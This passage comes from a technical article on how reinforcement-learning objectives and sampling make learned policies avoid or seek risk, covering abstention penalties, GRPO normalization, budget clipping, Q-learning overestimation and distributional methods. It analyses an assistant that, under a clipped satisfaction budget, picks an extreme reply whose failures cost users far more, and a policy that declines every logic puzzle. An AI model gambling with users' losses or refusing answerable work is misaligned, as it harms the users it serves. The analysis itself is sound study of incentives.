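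The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems. We can use their reported shares of correct and wrong answers to work out how each policy would score under other penalties.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at penalty 0 | At penalty 1 | At penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | **88.6** | 77.2 | −25.4 |
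| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 87.6 | **81.4** | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | **35.4** |

At each penalty in this table, the policy trained on that penalty scores best. In the full comparison of five penalties, this was true for three, and policies trained on neighboring penalties scored close to each other at the other two. The first step toward caution removed five wrong answers per 100 questions and lost one correct answer. Moving from a penalty of 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers but lost about 25 correct ones, which makes sense only when errors are very harmful.

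### One policy for every penalty

A company might prefer one model that adjusts to whatever penalty the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, but their model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. An earlier attempt called Explicit Risk Thresholding failed altogether. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced that failure to the training algorithm.

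The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1. Training therefore pushes equally hard toward abstaining under either penalty. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that mix correct, wrong and abstaining answers, and such groups were rare.

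He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, questions with high targets dominate the updates, because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1. So the researchers multiplied all rewards at target t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training. For any b, the best policy still answers exactly when its confidence exceeds t. In practice, however, a model trained with b fixed at 1 didn't distinguish between the targets, and the abstention rates of one trained with b fixed at 0 fluctuated sharply.

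The final method worked on a model with 4 billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the highest target, since its accuracy should have reached 90%. It fell furthest short on a set of obscure factual questions. When it had to answer all of them, it got fewer than 5% right. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy generally met the target.

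A different approach pays for calibrated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence c along with its answer. The reward is

y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model with a chance q of being right, the expected reward is highest when it reports c = q, and it then equals q². The model therefore does best by being as accurate as it can and reporting its confidence honestly.

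This reward is closely related to the one with explicit targets, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose a correct answer (y = 1) scores 1 − t, a wrong one (y = 0) scores −t, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is at least t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, its score is the integral of (y − t) from t = 0 to t = c, or cy − c²/2. Twice that is 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)² because y is always 0 or 1. A confidence report leaves the decision to the user, who can apply any threshold to it. In their comparison, the confidence method had the better average score with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and explicit targets did better with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146).

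### Losses the policy never pays

A stopping rule can change the effective reward without the designer intending it. Suppose a trading policy has $10 and one decision left. It can gain $40 for sure, or take a coin flip that wins or loses $100. The flip is worth $0 on average, but if the policy can lose no more than its $10, the flip is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the policy takes it.

Now suppose the episode continues and future rounds are worth V dollars to a policy that still has money. The sure gain is then worth 40 + V and the flip is worth 45 + V/2, so the policy takes the $40 if V exceeds $10. The same stopping rule encourages gambling at the end of an episode and caution earlier on.

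Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work this out in general. A policy starts with a budget, and each reward R changes it:

new budget = b + max(−b, R).

The budget can't fall below zero, and the episode ends if it reaches zero. The policy therefore receives a clipped reward, max(−b, R). With t steps completed, the value of having a budget b is

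v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b)·v_{t+1}(b′),

where the sum covers every positive budget b′ that the policy might have after the next step. The researchers call the first term *limited liability*, a phrase from company law, where shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It favors gambling because a loss beyond the budget costs nothing extra. The second is the *survival* term, and it favors caution because a policy that runs out of budget forfeits all later rewards.

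The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The user leaves when that budget runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, deeply detailed one.

| Reply | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 and one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
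| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | **7** | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | **9** |

With a budget of 10, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as a loss of 10. The extreme answer fails half as often as the moderate one, so the assistant chooses it, even though its failures are five times as bad for the user.

This changes in a long conversation, because the extreme answer carries a 5% risk of losing all later rewards, while asking for more detail carries none. But asking gives up 8 points immediately and leaves the budget at 11, whereas a successful answer would have raised it to 20, so asking is worthwhile only when many steps remain. In their calculations, the best policy stops choosing the risky reply once the horizon exceeds some length between 100 and 200 steps. With a large enough budget, the assistant gives the moderate answer because it can absorb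 a bad result.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of this pattern for general problems. A policy with enough budget picks the option with the highest true expected reward, and it needs less budget to do so as the end approaches. A policy with a low budget gambles near the end if the favorable outcomes are attractive enough, but tends to play safe when the end is far off. The delivery robot in Baumann and colleagues' example avoided the dangerous route on long series of trips for the same reason.

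These results are about optimal policies, which the researchers computed by working backward from the last step with known probabilities, without training any networks. The policies are risk-neutral in the clipped reward throughout. They look risk-seeking only when we measure the full loss, including the part that the user bears.

### A small test on language models

The researchers also gave five language models a simple version of the problem. The player starts with $1 and each round chooses either a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends early if the money runs out. In the prompt, they asked each model to maximize expected returns and to take as much time as it needed.

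In a game of three rounds, the golden coin is the better first choice, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 compared with $6.50 for silver. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, chose gold. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver. In a game of ten rounds, all five correctly chose silver. The reasoning models switched to silver in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly and intuitively.

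Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret the quick answers as implicit risk aversion. A simpler explanation is that the models overlooked the limit on losses. Without that limit, silver pays $1 per round on average and gold pays $0, so a risk-neutral player would also choose silver. Even the deliberate answers are imperfect evidence that the models understood the incentive. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right coin but counted a full $10 loss in the last round, when a player with $1 could lose only $1. The researchers present the test as an illustration without statistical weight. Since the prompt told the models what to maximize, it tested whether they could work out the best move, not what attitude to risk they would show without such an instruction.

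### Changing the reward or the horizon

Punishing the worst outcome more severely doesn't stop the assistant from gambling under the clipped reward, because a loss of 1,000 still counts as a loss of 10 when the budget is 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for a safe outcome instead. With one step left, a bonus of more than 8 points for the neutral result makes asking for more detail the best choice. This prevents the disaster, but the user gets a reply worth 1 instead of a moderate answer worth 7 on average.

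The researchers prove that such a bonus exists if some safe action shares no possible outcome with the harmful one. Otherwise, it may not exist. They say that if the assistant could not ask for more detail, no change to the rewards would reliably prevent the disaster. That is slightly too strong for the last step of their example, because only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied. Changing the reward for that result from −20 to +1 would raise the moderate answer's value to 9.1, just above the extreme answer's 9, but it would also reward the assistant for dissatisfying people.

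A designer who writes the training program can take the more direct option of subtracting the full loss even though the episode ends. With one step left, the assistant would then compare 7 with 4.5 and give the moderate answer. This requires the training program to measure the loss. If a dissatisfied user simply leaves, the program may have no record of whether the loss was 20 or 100.

A second problem arises when a policy plans over a shorter period than its user cares about. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon until the safer action becomes optimal. They estimate that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the current position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. The extra steps take more computation, and too long a horizon can make a policy with a low budget overly cautious. The estimate also requires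 knowing the survival probabilities in advance, whereas a learner has to infer them from the episodes it sees.

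## How learning from limited samples favors or avoids variable outcomes

A learner seldom has the odds of a gamble in advance, so it estimates the value of each option from the results it observes. Its own choices determine which results it observes. A learner trained only to maximize average reward can therefore end up avoiding or seeking variable options.

Suppose a program chooses repeatedly between the sure $40 and the coin flip. It tries each once, then always picks the option with the higher average so far. If the first flip comes up tails, which happens half the time, the flip's average is $0 and the program never flips again. If it comes up heads, the program keeps flipping until the average drops below $40, then stops for good. About three quarters of such programs end up taking the $40 forever, although the flip is worth $50 on average. These programs have no utility function and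 compute only averages. They end up avoiding the flip because they correct an overestimate of its value by flipping more, but stop flipping once their estimate falls below $40 and so never correct it.

### The epsilon-greedy rule

Designers usually make a learner try options other than the one that looks best. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, the learner picks the option with the highest average so far with probability 1 − ε, and a random one from all the options with probability ε. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that this rule still favors certainty. They call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it picks options with equal means equally often. A bias between such options does not reduce expected reward, since every mixture of them is optimal, but it shows whether the algorithm favors or avoids risk.

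Their theorem has three conditions:

- The exploration rate ε falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. A rate of 1/t in round t qualifies.
- One option pays a fixed amount, and no other option has a higher mean.
- The rewards of the other options have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their means.

The probability of choosing the fixed option then approaches 1. The result also holds for an even chance of winning or losing a fixed amount, so it covers a choice between the coin flip and a sure $50.

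We can see why by tracking a total that rises by 50 for each head and falls by 50 for each tail. The flip has the higher average exactly when this total is above zero, and the algorithm then flips with probability 1 − ε/2. Below zero, it flips only when it explores, with probability ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the total changes about once per round above zero and once every 200 rounds below it. Steps up and down are equally likely, so the total keeps crossing zero, but it spends most of its time below. For a fixed ε, approximating the total as a continuous random walk, we find that the flip has the higher average about 19% of the time when ε is 0.1 and 7% when ε is 0.01, and this share approaches zero as ε does.

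Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations to see how much the conditions matter. The algorithm also chose the sure option over one with a lopsided (exponential) distribution. When every option varied, it still favored the least variable one but no longer chose it exclusively.

The bias lowers reward when the variable option is better. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, report a simulation with three options. One always paid 0, one paid a random amount between −1 and 1.2 (0.1 on average), and one was clearly bad. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm still chose the sure 0 more than half the time. The exploration rate of 1/t explains much of this, because it produces only about 7.5 random picks in 1,000 rounds, split among the three options. A learner that has stopped choosing the variable option therefore tries it only two or three times in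 1,000 rounds, and about five times in a million. The algorithm does eventually find the better option, but this can take longer than any practical training run.

Haupt and Narayanan worry about lenders in particular, because a lender whose algorithm rejects applicants with erratic credit records never learns how many of them would have repaid.

### Two corrections

One correction divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that option at the time. Flips then move the total further when the algorithm is less likely to flip. If the probability of flipping is p, each flip moves the total by 50/√p instead of 50, so the average squared movement per round is p × 50²/p = 50², whether the total is above or below zero. The total is then equally likely to be on either side of zero, and the algorithm picks both options equally often.

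The proof covers two options with a mean of zero, one of which has a fixed outcome, and requires exploration to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the preference for the sure option came back when Haupt and Narayanan added a third, worse option or let exploration fall as 1/t.

Although dividing by the probability itself gives an unbiased estimate of each option's mean, it made the algorithm favor the variable option in simulation. With this divisor, the total moves faster below zero than above it, so it spends most of its time above zero.

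The other correction adds a bonus to the average of each option,

ρ·√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the option and ρ sets the size of the bonus. With ρ = 2, an option that the algorithm has tried five times by round 1,000 gets a bonus of about 2.4, and one that it has tried 900 times gets less than 0.2. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, that difference is enough to make the algorithm try the neglected option again. This correction works for any number of options with equal means, provided ρ is large enough. With ρ = 0.02, the simulated algorithm was risk-averse again.

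### The hot stove effect

Researchers studying organizations and animal behavior had described the same mechanism years earlier. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the *hot stove effect*. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove or a cold one. Denrell and March argue that apparent risk aversion in people and firms may come from repeating what has worked, which biases learning against risky and new alternatives. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also keeps the learner longer with bad alternatives.

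Even a risk-neutral decision-maker who follows an optimal learning policy can come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same mean, according to *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007). When each trial requires giving something up, it can be right to stop before the estimate is accurate. Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when the learner chooses a disliked option less often instead of dropping it, and that most learners who update by Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's value.

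*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* finds that learners can instead become risk-seeking when a gamble's rare results are the bad ones. A gamble that pays $55 nine times in ten and $5 otherwise is worth $50 on average, but after five tries 59% of learners will have seen only the $55. The same theory implies that people take more risks when they learn what the option they turned down would have paid, because they can then correct a low estimate of a gamble even while avoiding it.

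*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) showed how a learner might acquire this bias without anyone designing it. In earlier experiments, live bumblebees had made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microliters of nectar, and few to flowers that held 6 microliters a third of the time. The usual explanation was a curved utility for nectar. Niv and colleagues simulated bees with small neural networks and let the learning rules evolve over 500 generations, selecting bees only for how much nectar they collected. The better flower color changed at some point in each bee's life, so bees that learned quickly did well.

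Evolved bees then chose between flowers that always held 0.5 microliters of nectar and flowers that held 1 microliter half the time. They clearly preferred the constant flowers. So did bees that had evolved where every flower of a given color held the same amount, and that had therefore never encountered a color with variable rewards.

The evolved learning rate was about 0.8, meaning that each visit moved a bee's estimate 80% of the way to the latest result. An estimate of 0.5 drops to 0.1 after one empty flower and stays there until the bee tries that color again. Niv and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions about how bees choose, that any learning rate above zero makes the bees visit the variable flower less than half the time, and that higher rates strengthen this risk aversion, which in this case is a side effect of learning quickly in a changing world.

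### The opposite bias in Q-learning

Some learning methods overrate variable options instead. *Q-learning*, the method behind the deep Q-network that played Atari games, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterward. After each step it moves this estimate toward

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The trouble comes from the maximum, because the action with the highest estimate is often one that the learner has overestimated.

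Suppose a move leads to a position with two coin flips to choose from, each paying $100 or nothing, and the learner has tried each flip once. It values the position at the higher of the two average payoffs, which is $100 unless both flips came up tails. Its estimate is therefore $75 on average, although the position is worth $50. The learner would then pass up a sure $60 to get there. If it has tried each flip four times, its estimate averages about $64. Two sure payments of $50 would produce no error, so the bias favors positions with variable results.

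van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, traced Q-learning's poor performance in some random environments to this *maximization bias*. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors of any kind can cause it, even when the estimates are correct on average. If a situation has m equally good actions, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.82 for ten actions.

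"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares the deep Q-network's value estimates with the returns it actually earned. In the six Atari games shown, the estimates were consistently too high, and in the two most extreme cases the network's scores dropped when the overestimates began. The games had no randomness, so these errors came from the network's imperfect approximations. The bias therefore favors actions whose value the network estimates poorly, whether or not their results vary.

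This overestimation differs from the exploration bonus in Haupt and Narayanan's second correction. The bonus directs the learner to options it knows little about and shrinks as the learner tries them. An overestimate can arise after the learner has updated on its data, and Q-learning then carries the error into its estimates for the situations that lead there. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the policy would not change, but in practice the errors differ between actions.

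*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates from different samples. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value, so a lucky run in the first set doesn't inflate the value, although the method can underestimate values instead. Double DQN, the version for deep networks, brought the estimates much closer to the true returns and improved scores in several games. Its two networks aren't fully separate because one is an older copy of the other, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

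Q-learning can also show the hot stove effect, so the direction of its bias depends on the problem. In an example from *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020), going right ends the game and going left leads to a noisy branch that is no better. Early in training, Q-learning goes left too often. Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse in a problem with a single repeated choice. One arm of a slot machine paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the other always paid 0. All 100 Q-learners started by choosing the better arm and ended up choosing the arm that paid nothing.

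The step size helps explain this result. These learners always moved their estimates 5% of the way to the latest reward, so the estimates never settled on an exact value. If a learner estimates only the next reward, its estimate for the noisy arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Eventually that estimate drops below zero, and the learner switches to the dull arm. The dull arm's reward is always exactly what the learner expects, so the learner has no reason to switch back. When Vivanti and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the dull arm's rewards, most learners ended up on the better arm.

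### Unequal weights on good and bad surprises

The biases so far come from which results a learner sees. Another source is how much it learns from each one. In 2002 Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed a rule that treats good and bad surprises differently. If V is the estimated value of an option and δ is the latest result minus V, the rule changes V by

- α(1 − κ)δ when δ is positive,
- α(1 + κ)δ when δ is negative,

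where α is the learning rate and κ lies between −1 and 1. For the coin flip, the upward and downward changes balance when (1 − κ)(100 − V) = (1 + κ)V, which gives V = 50(1 − κ). With κ = 0.2, bad surprises count one and a half times as much as good ones, and the estimate averages $40. The learner is then indifferent between the flip and the sure $40. With κ = −0.2 it values the flip at $60.

Mihatsch and Neuneier designed the rule to produce a chosen attitude to risk, but a learner could acquire unequal weights by accident. Suppose a designer stabilizes training by capping every surprise at $1 in either direction, and the option is a 10% chance of $100. The cap cuts the surprise of a win from nearly $100 to $1. Once the estimate V is below $1, the surprise of a loss is only V, so the cap doesn't affect it. Upward and downward changes balance when 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × V, so the estimate settles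 near $0.11, although the option is worth $10. Unlike the error in an ordinary average, this error remains however much data the learner collects.

### What noise costs a learner

Even without any of these biases, variable rewards make learning slower. If the mean rewards of two options differ by d and a single reward has standard deviation s, telling the options apart takes on the order of (s/d)² samples. This is because the standard deviation of an average of n rewards is s/√n, which falls to d when n = (s/d)².

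The coin flip pays $10 more on average than the sure $40 (d), and its standard deviation is $50 (s), so (s/d)² is 25. The average payoff is still below $40 about 11% of the time after 25 flips, and less than 2% of the time after 100. If the sure amount is $49, d falls to $1, and it takes about a hundred times as many flips to distinguish the two options as reliably.

Noise means a learner needs extra training episodes, and whoever runs the training pays for them. Once the learner has enough data, this expense ends, and the flip is worth its full $50 to a risk-neutral learner. An employer, by contrast, has to pay a risk-averse worker a premium for as long as the worker's pay varies, even if both know the odds exactly.

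The two drawbacks can look alike if training stops early. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, an option's probability recovers slowly once it has fallen close to zero. The average push toward flipping drops from 2.5η for a policy that flips half the time to about 0.1η for one that flips 1% of the time. A few unlucky early results, combined with large steps, could therefore leave the policy on the sure option for a long time, even though the expected update always favors the flip.

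### Right-or-wrong rewards in language-model training

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several common methods for training language models on right-or-wrong rewards maximize the average of h(p) over all questions. Here p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and h is a function that rises with p and is the only difference between the methods.

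For the basic policy-gradient rule, h(p) = p. Another method samples several answers and trains on the correct ones, giving each question the same total weight. This makes h close to the logarithm of p. GRPO, the algorithm that He and colleagues modified, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers. With right-or-wrong rewards and a large group, that is √(p(1 − p)). The division therefore multiplies the push on each question by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of

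h(p) = 2 arcsin(√p).

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same function in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The slope of h is the weight each method gives to a small increase in the chance of success.

| Chance of success p | Basic rule | GRPO | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 |

Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly could rise from 50% to 51% on one question, or from 1% to 2% on another. The basic rule gives these gains equal weight. GRPO's objective gives the second about four times as much weight as the first, and the logarithm gives it about 35 times as much.

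The function h reweights questions against each other, because its input is the chance of success on a question, not the reward for an answer. It resembles a utility function, and below p = 0.5 GRPO's version flattens as a risk-averse person's does. On any single question, though, the best policy under every rising h is the one with the highest chance of success. Two ways of solving a problem that are each right 60% of the time are treated the same, and their rewards have the same variance, because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward depends only on the chance of success. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't create a dislike of variance within a question.

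Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to h(p) = p. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would do so under all of them. The choice can matter when a model has to give up accuracy on some questions to gain it on others, but they say the practical effects are hard to predict.

When rewards can take three or more values and groups are small, GRPO can fail to favor the option with the higher expected reward. Suppose it samples eight answers to the choice between $40 and the coin flip, with one point per dollar, and only one answer takes the flip. That answer's adjusted reward is +2.65 if the coin comes up heads and −2.65 if it comes up tails. These cancel on average, so such groups don't push the policy toward the flip, even though it is worth $10 more on average. If the gamble is instead a 10% chance of $1,000, such groups push the policy away from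 it on average, even though its expected value is $100. When only one answer in a group gambles, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the win, so the average push depends only on how often the gamble beats the sure amount.

The distortion shrinks when each group contains many answers of both kinds. It disappears when the training program subtracts the group's mean but skips the division, as He and colleagues did. The lone flip then gets +52.5 for heads and −35 for tails, so the average update favors flipping.

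This evidence doesn't show how strongly these effects shape large language models. Haupt and Narayanan, Niv and colleagues, and Vivanti and colleagues studied learners with a handful of estimates or very small networks. The Atari networks had about 1.5 million parameters, and Davis and Recht's results are derivations. None of this work involved training a large language model on gambles with equal means and different variances. A direct test would train one on such gambles, varying the group size and the amount of exploration, and measure its certainty equivalents on new gambles.

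The closest case so far is Mohamadi and colleagues' policy that declined every logic puzzle. Declining may have been the right choice early on, when the model made too many mistakes for answering to yield more reward. But a policy that always declines gets no feedback on answers, so it can't learn that answering could yield more reward later.

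## Training objectives that include risk sensitivity

A learner can learn to avoid or favor variable results by accident, because of the results it happens to see. Designers can also train a policy to be cautious by having it maximize something other than the average return. The usual alternatives each reduce the distribution of returns to one number, but they differ in which parts of the distribution they count.

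### Three replacements for the mean

*Exponential utility* applies constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to the return G. Its certainty equivalent is −(1/a)·ln E[exp(−aG)], where a is the coefficient of risk aversion. *Mean-variance* objectives subtract a variance penalty weighted by k, giving E[G] − k·Var(G). *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, which equals the ordinary mean when α is 1.

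With one point of reward per dollar, all of these value the sure $40 at $40. They differ on the coin flip.

| Objective | Setting | Value of the flip | Takes the $40 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | $50 | never |
| Exponential utility | a = 0.01 | about $38 | a is above about 0.008 |
| Mean minus k times variance | k = 0.005 | $37.50 | k is above 0.004 |
| CVaR | worst half | $0 | α is below about 0.83 |

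Exponential utility gives heavy weight to rare, large losses. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000 costs $1 on average, but a policy with a = 0.01 would pay up to about $314 to avoid it. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) points out that as a grows, the certainty equivalent falls toward the worst possible result. A negative value of a makes the policy risk-seeking, and in the extreme only the best possible result affects its choices.

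A variance penalty treats unexpectedly high returns as risk. Suppose the penalty coefficient k is 0.004 and heads pays $250 instead of $100. The flip then scores 125 − 62.5 = 62.5. If heads pays $500, the mean rises to 250, but the penalty also rises to 250 and the score drops to 0. The policy would choose the $250 flip over the $500 flip, even though the $500 flip never pays less. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, describe a correction that ignores the part of a high return that would lower the score, so every flip with a prize above $250 scores 62.5.

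CVaR doesn't penalize good results, but it leaves them out. When CVaR is computed over the worst half of cases, a coin flip for a million dollars or nothing is worth $0, so the policy would prefer one sure dollar.

A stricter test, *second-order stochastic dominance*, avoids choosing a single setting. One option dominates another if its CVaR is at least as high for every fraction α. A sure $50 dominates the flip, so no risk-averse person would prefer the flip. The sure $40 doesn't dominate it, because its average is higher over the worst half of cases but lower over all cases. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Expectations* that policies chosen by trading off the mean against a risk measure can be dominated, as in the example with the $500 prize. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including the $40 and the flip, so their algorithm searches for a policy that no alternative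 dominates.

### Learning the whole distribution

Applying any of these objectives requires more information about an action than its average return. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole probability distribution of an action's return. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced an influential version called C51, which modifies the deep Q-network.

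For each action, C51 outputs probabilities for 51 fixed possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. After each step, it builds a target for these probabilities:

1. Take the predicted distribution for the best action in the new situation.
2. Multiply each possible return by the discount factor and add the reward just received.
3. Split the probability of each resulting value between the two nearest fixed returns, in proportion to how close they are.
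4. Adjust the network so that its prediction moves toward this distribution.

Suppose the fixed returns are $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and the discount factor is 0.9. A move pays $3 and leads to the coin flip, so the possible returns are $3 and $93, each with probability one half. The $3 return lies between $0 and $10, so its probability of one half is split, with 0.35 going to $0 and 0.15 to $10. In the same way, $90 gets 0.35 and $100 gets 0.15. The mean is still $48, but the variance rises from 2,025 to 2,046.

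C51 ranks actions by the mean of their predicted return distributions and takes the highest-ranked one, so it remains risk-neutral. Given a choice between a certain $40 and a coin flip that pays $0 or $100, it would predict a single spike at $40 for the first option and two equal spikes at $0 and $100 for the second. The means are $40 and $50, so it would choose the coin flip.

Although C51 chooses actions using only the mean of the return distribution it learns, its median score across 57 Atari games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for the original deep Q-network. Bellemare and colleagues found it surprising that learning the distribution helped such a policy. They suggest that it makes learning more stable when the network can only approximate returns. In Space Invaders, for example, the prediction for a risky shot kept the returns from losing and surviving separate instead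 of averaging them into a return that would never occur.

The mean is also the only part of the prediction that is guaranteed to converge. A certain $50 and a coin flip between $0 and $100 have the same mean, so they tie. Bellemare and colleagues show that with some tie-breaking rules, the prediction for the preceding step can alternate between the two forever, while its mean stays at $50.

### Acting on a distorted distribution

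*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the task that remains after learning the distribution as turning it into a single number that expresses the desired attitude to risk. A convenient way to do this starts from quantiles, where the quantile at level τ is the return that a fraction τ of cases fall at or below. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) replaced C51's fixed returns with estimates of a fixed set of quantiles.

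To learn the quantile at 0.1, for example, the basic method raises its estimate by a step of 0.1 whenever a result is higher and lowers it by a step of 0.9 whenever a result is lower. The steps balance on average when one result in ten is lower than the estimate. This resembles Mihatsch and Neuneier's unequal weights on good and bad surprises, except that the step doesn't depend on the size of the surprise.

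Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes any level τ as input and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. For the coin flip, it should output $0 when τ is below 0.5 and $100 when τ is above. To value an action, the program draws 32 levels at random and averages the outputs. If it draws τ evenly from 0 to 1, the average estimates the mean, $50. If it draws τ only from 0 to 0.5, the average estimates the CVaR over the worst half, $0.

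Other distortions shift τ instead of cutting off part of its range. One converts τ to a z-score, adds a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. Another is modeled on how people weight probabilities.

| How the program distorts τ | Share of draws that give $100 | Value of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 50% | $50 | Flip |
| Worst half only | 0% | $0 | $40 |
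| Shift down by 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | $31 | $40 |
| Human-like weighting | 44% | $44 | Flip |
| Shift up by 1.5 standard deviations | 93% | $93 | Flip |

The distortion has to apply during training as well as afterward, because an action's predicted return depends on how later actions are chosen. If a designer trains a network to maximize the mean return and only then starts choosing actions by the worst half of the predicted returns, those predictions still describe what would happen if a risk-neutral policy took over after the next step.

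Dabney and colleagues tested several distortions on six Atari games and compared ordinary average scores. Both strongly risk-averse policies did much better than the risk-neutral one in Asterix and Assault, but CVaR over the worst tenth did worse in two other games. A risk-seeking policy did clearly worse than the risk-neutral one in three of the six games. A perfectly trained risk-neutral policy would have the highest average by definition, so the gains show that the objective also affected how well the networks learned. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games.

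Distributional methods aim to capture only the randomness in returns, not the learner's uncertainty about its own estimates. A policy trained with them could therefore be very cautious about a coin flip that occurred a thousand times in training, yet take no special care with an action that was barely tried.

### Learning an exponential utility from samples

Exponential utility doesn't require the whole distribution, but it is awkward to learn one result at a time. A running average of returns is a fair estimate of the mean, whereas the logarithm of a running average is a biased estimate of the certainty equivalent. Delétang and colleagues get around this with a rule that multiplies each surprise δ by

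2/(1 + exp(aδ)).

The weight is close to 2 for a very bad surprise and close to 0 for a very good one. When results are normally distributed, the estimate settles at exactly the certainty equivalent, but for other distributions the match is only approximate. On the coin flip with a = 0.01, the estimate would settle at about $37 instead of the certainty equivalent of $38.

Researchers trained networks with five risk attitudes, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, to cross a small grid and collect a reward. Stepping into water subtracted a point, and half the time wind pushed the policy in a random direction. The risk-averse policies took a long route away from the water, and the risk-seeking ones walked along its edge. Time spent in the water rose steadily from the most risk-averse policy to the most risk-seeking one. The risk-neutral policy had the highest average return. The most risk-averse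 policy avoided the water so cautiously that it sometimes ran out of time before reaching the reward.

In a second experiment, policies learned to choose between a fixed and a variable payoff over 20 rounds. Those trained to be more risk-averse generally accepted a lower fixed payoff, so the objective changed the risk premium. The policy trained to be risk-neutral was slightly risk-averse, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to random exploration during training. This suggests that accidental sources of caution can persist even when the training objective specifies a risk attitude.

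### Plans that look worse midway

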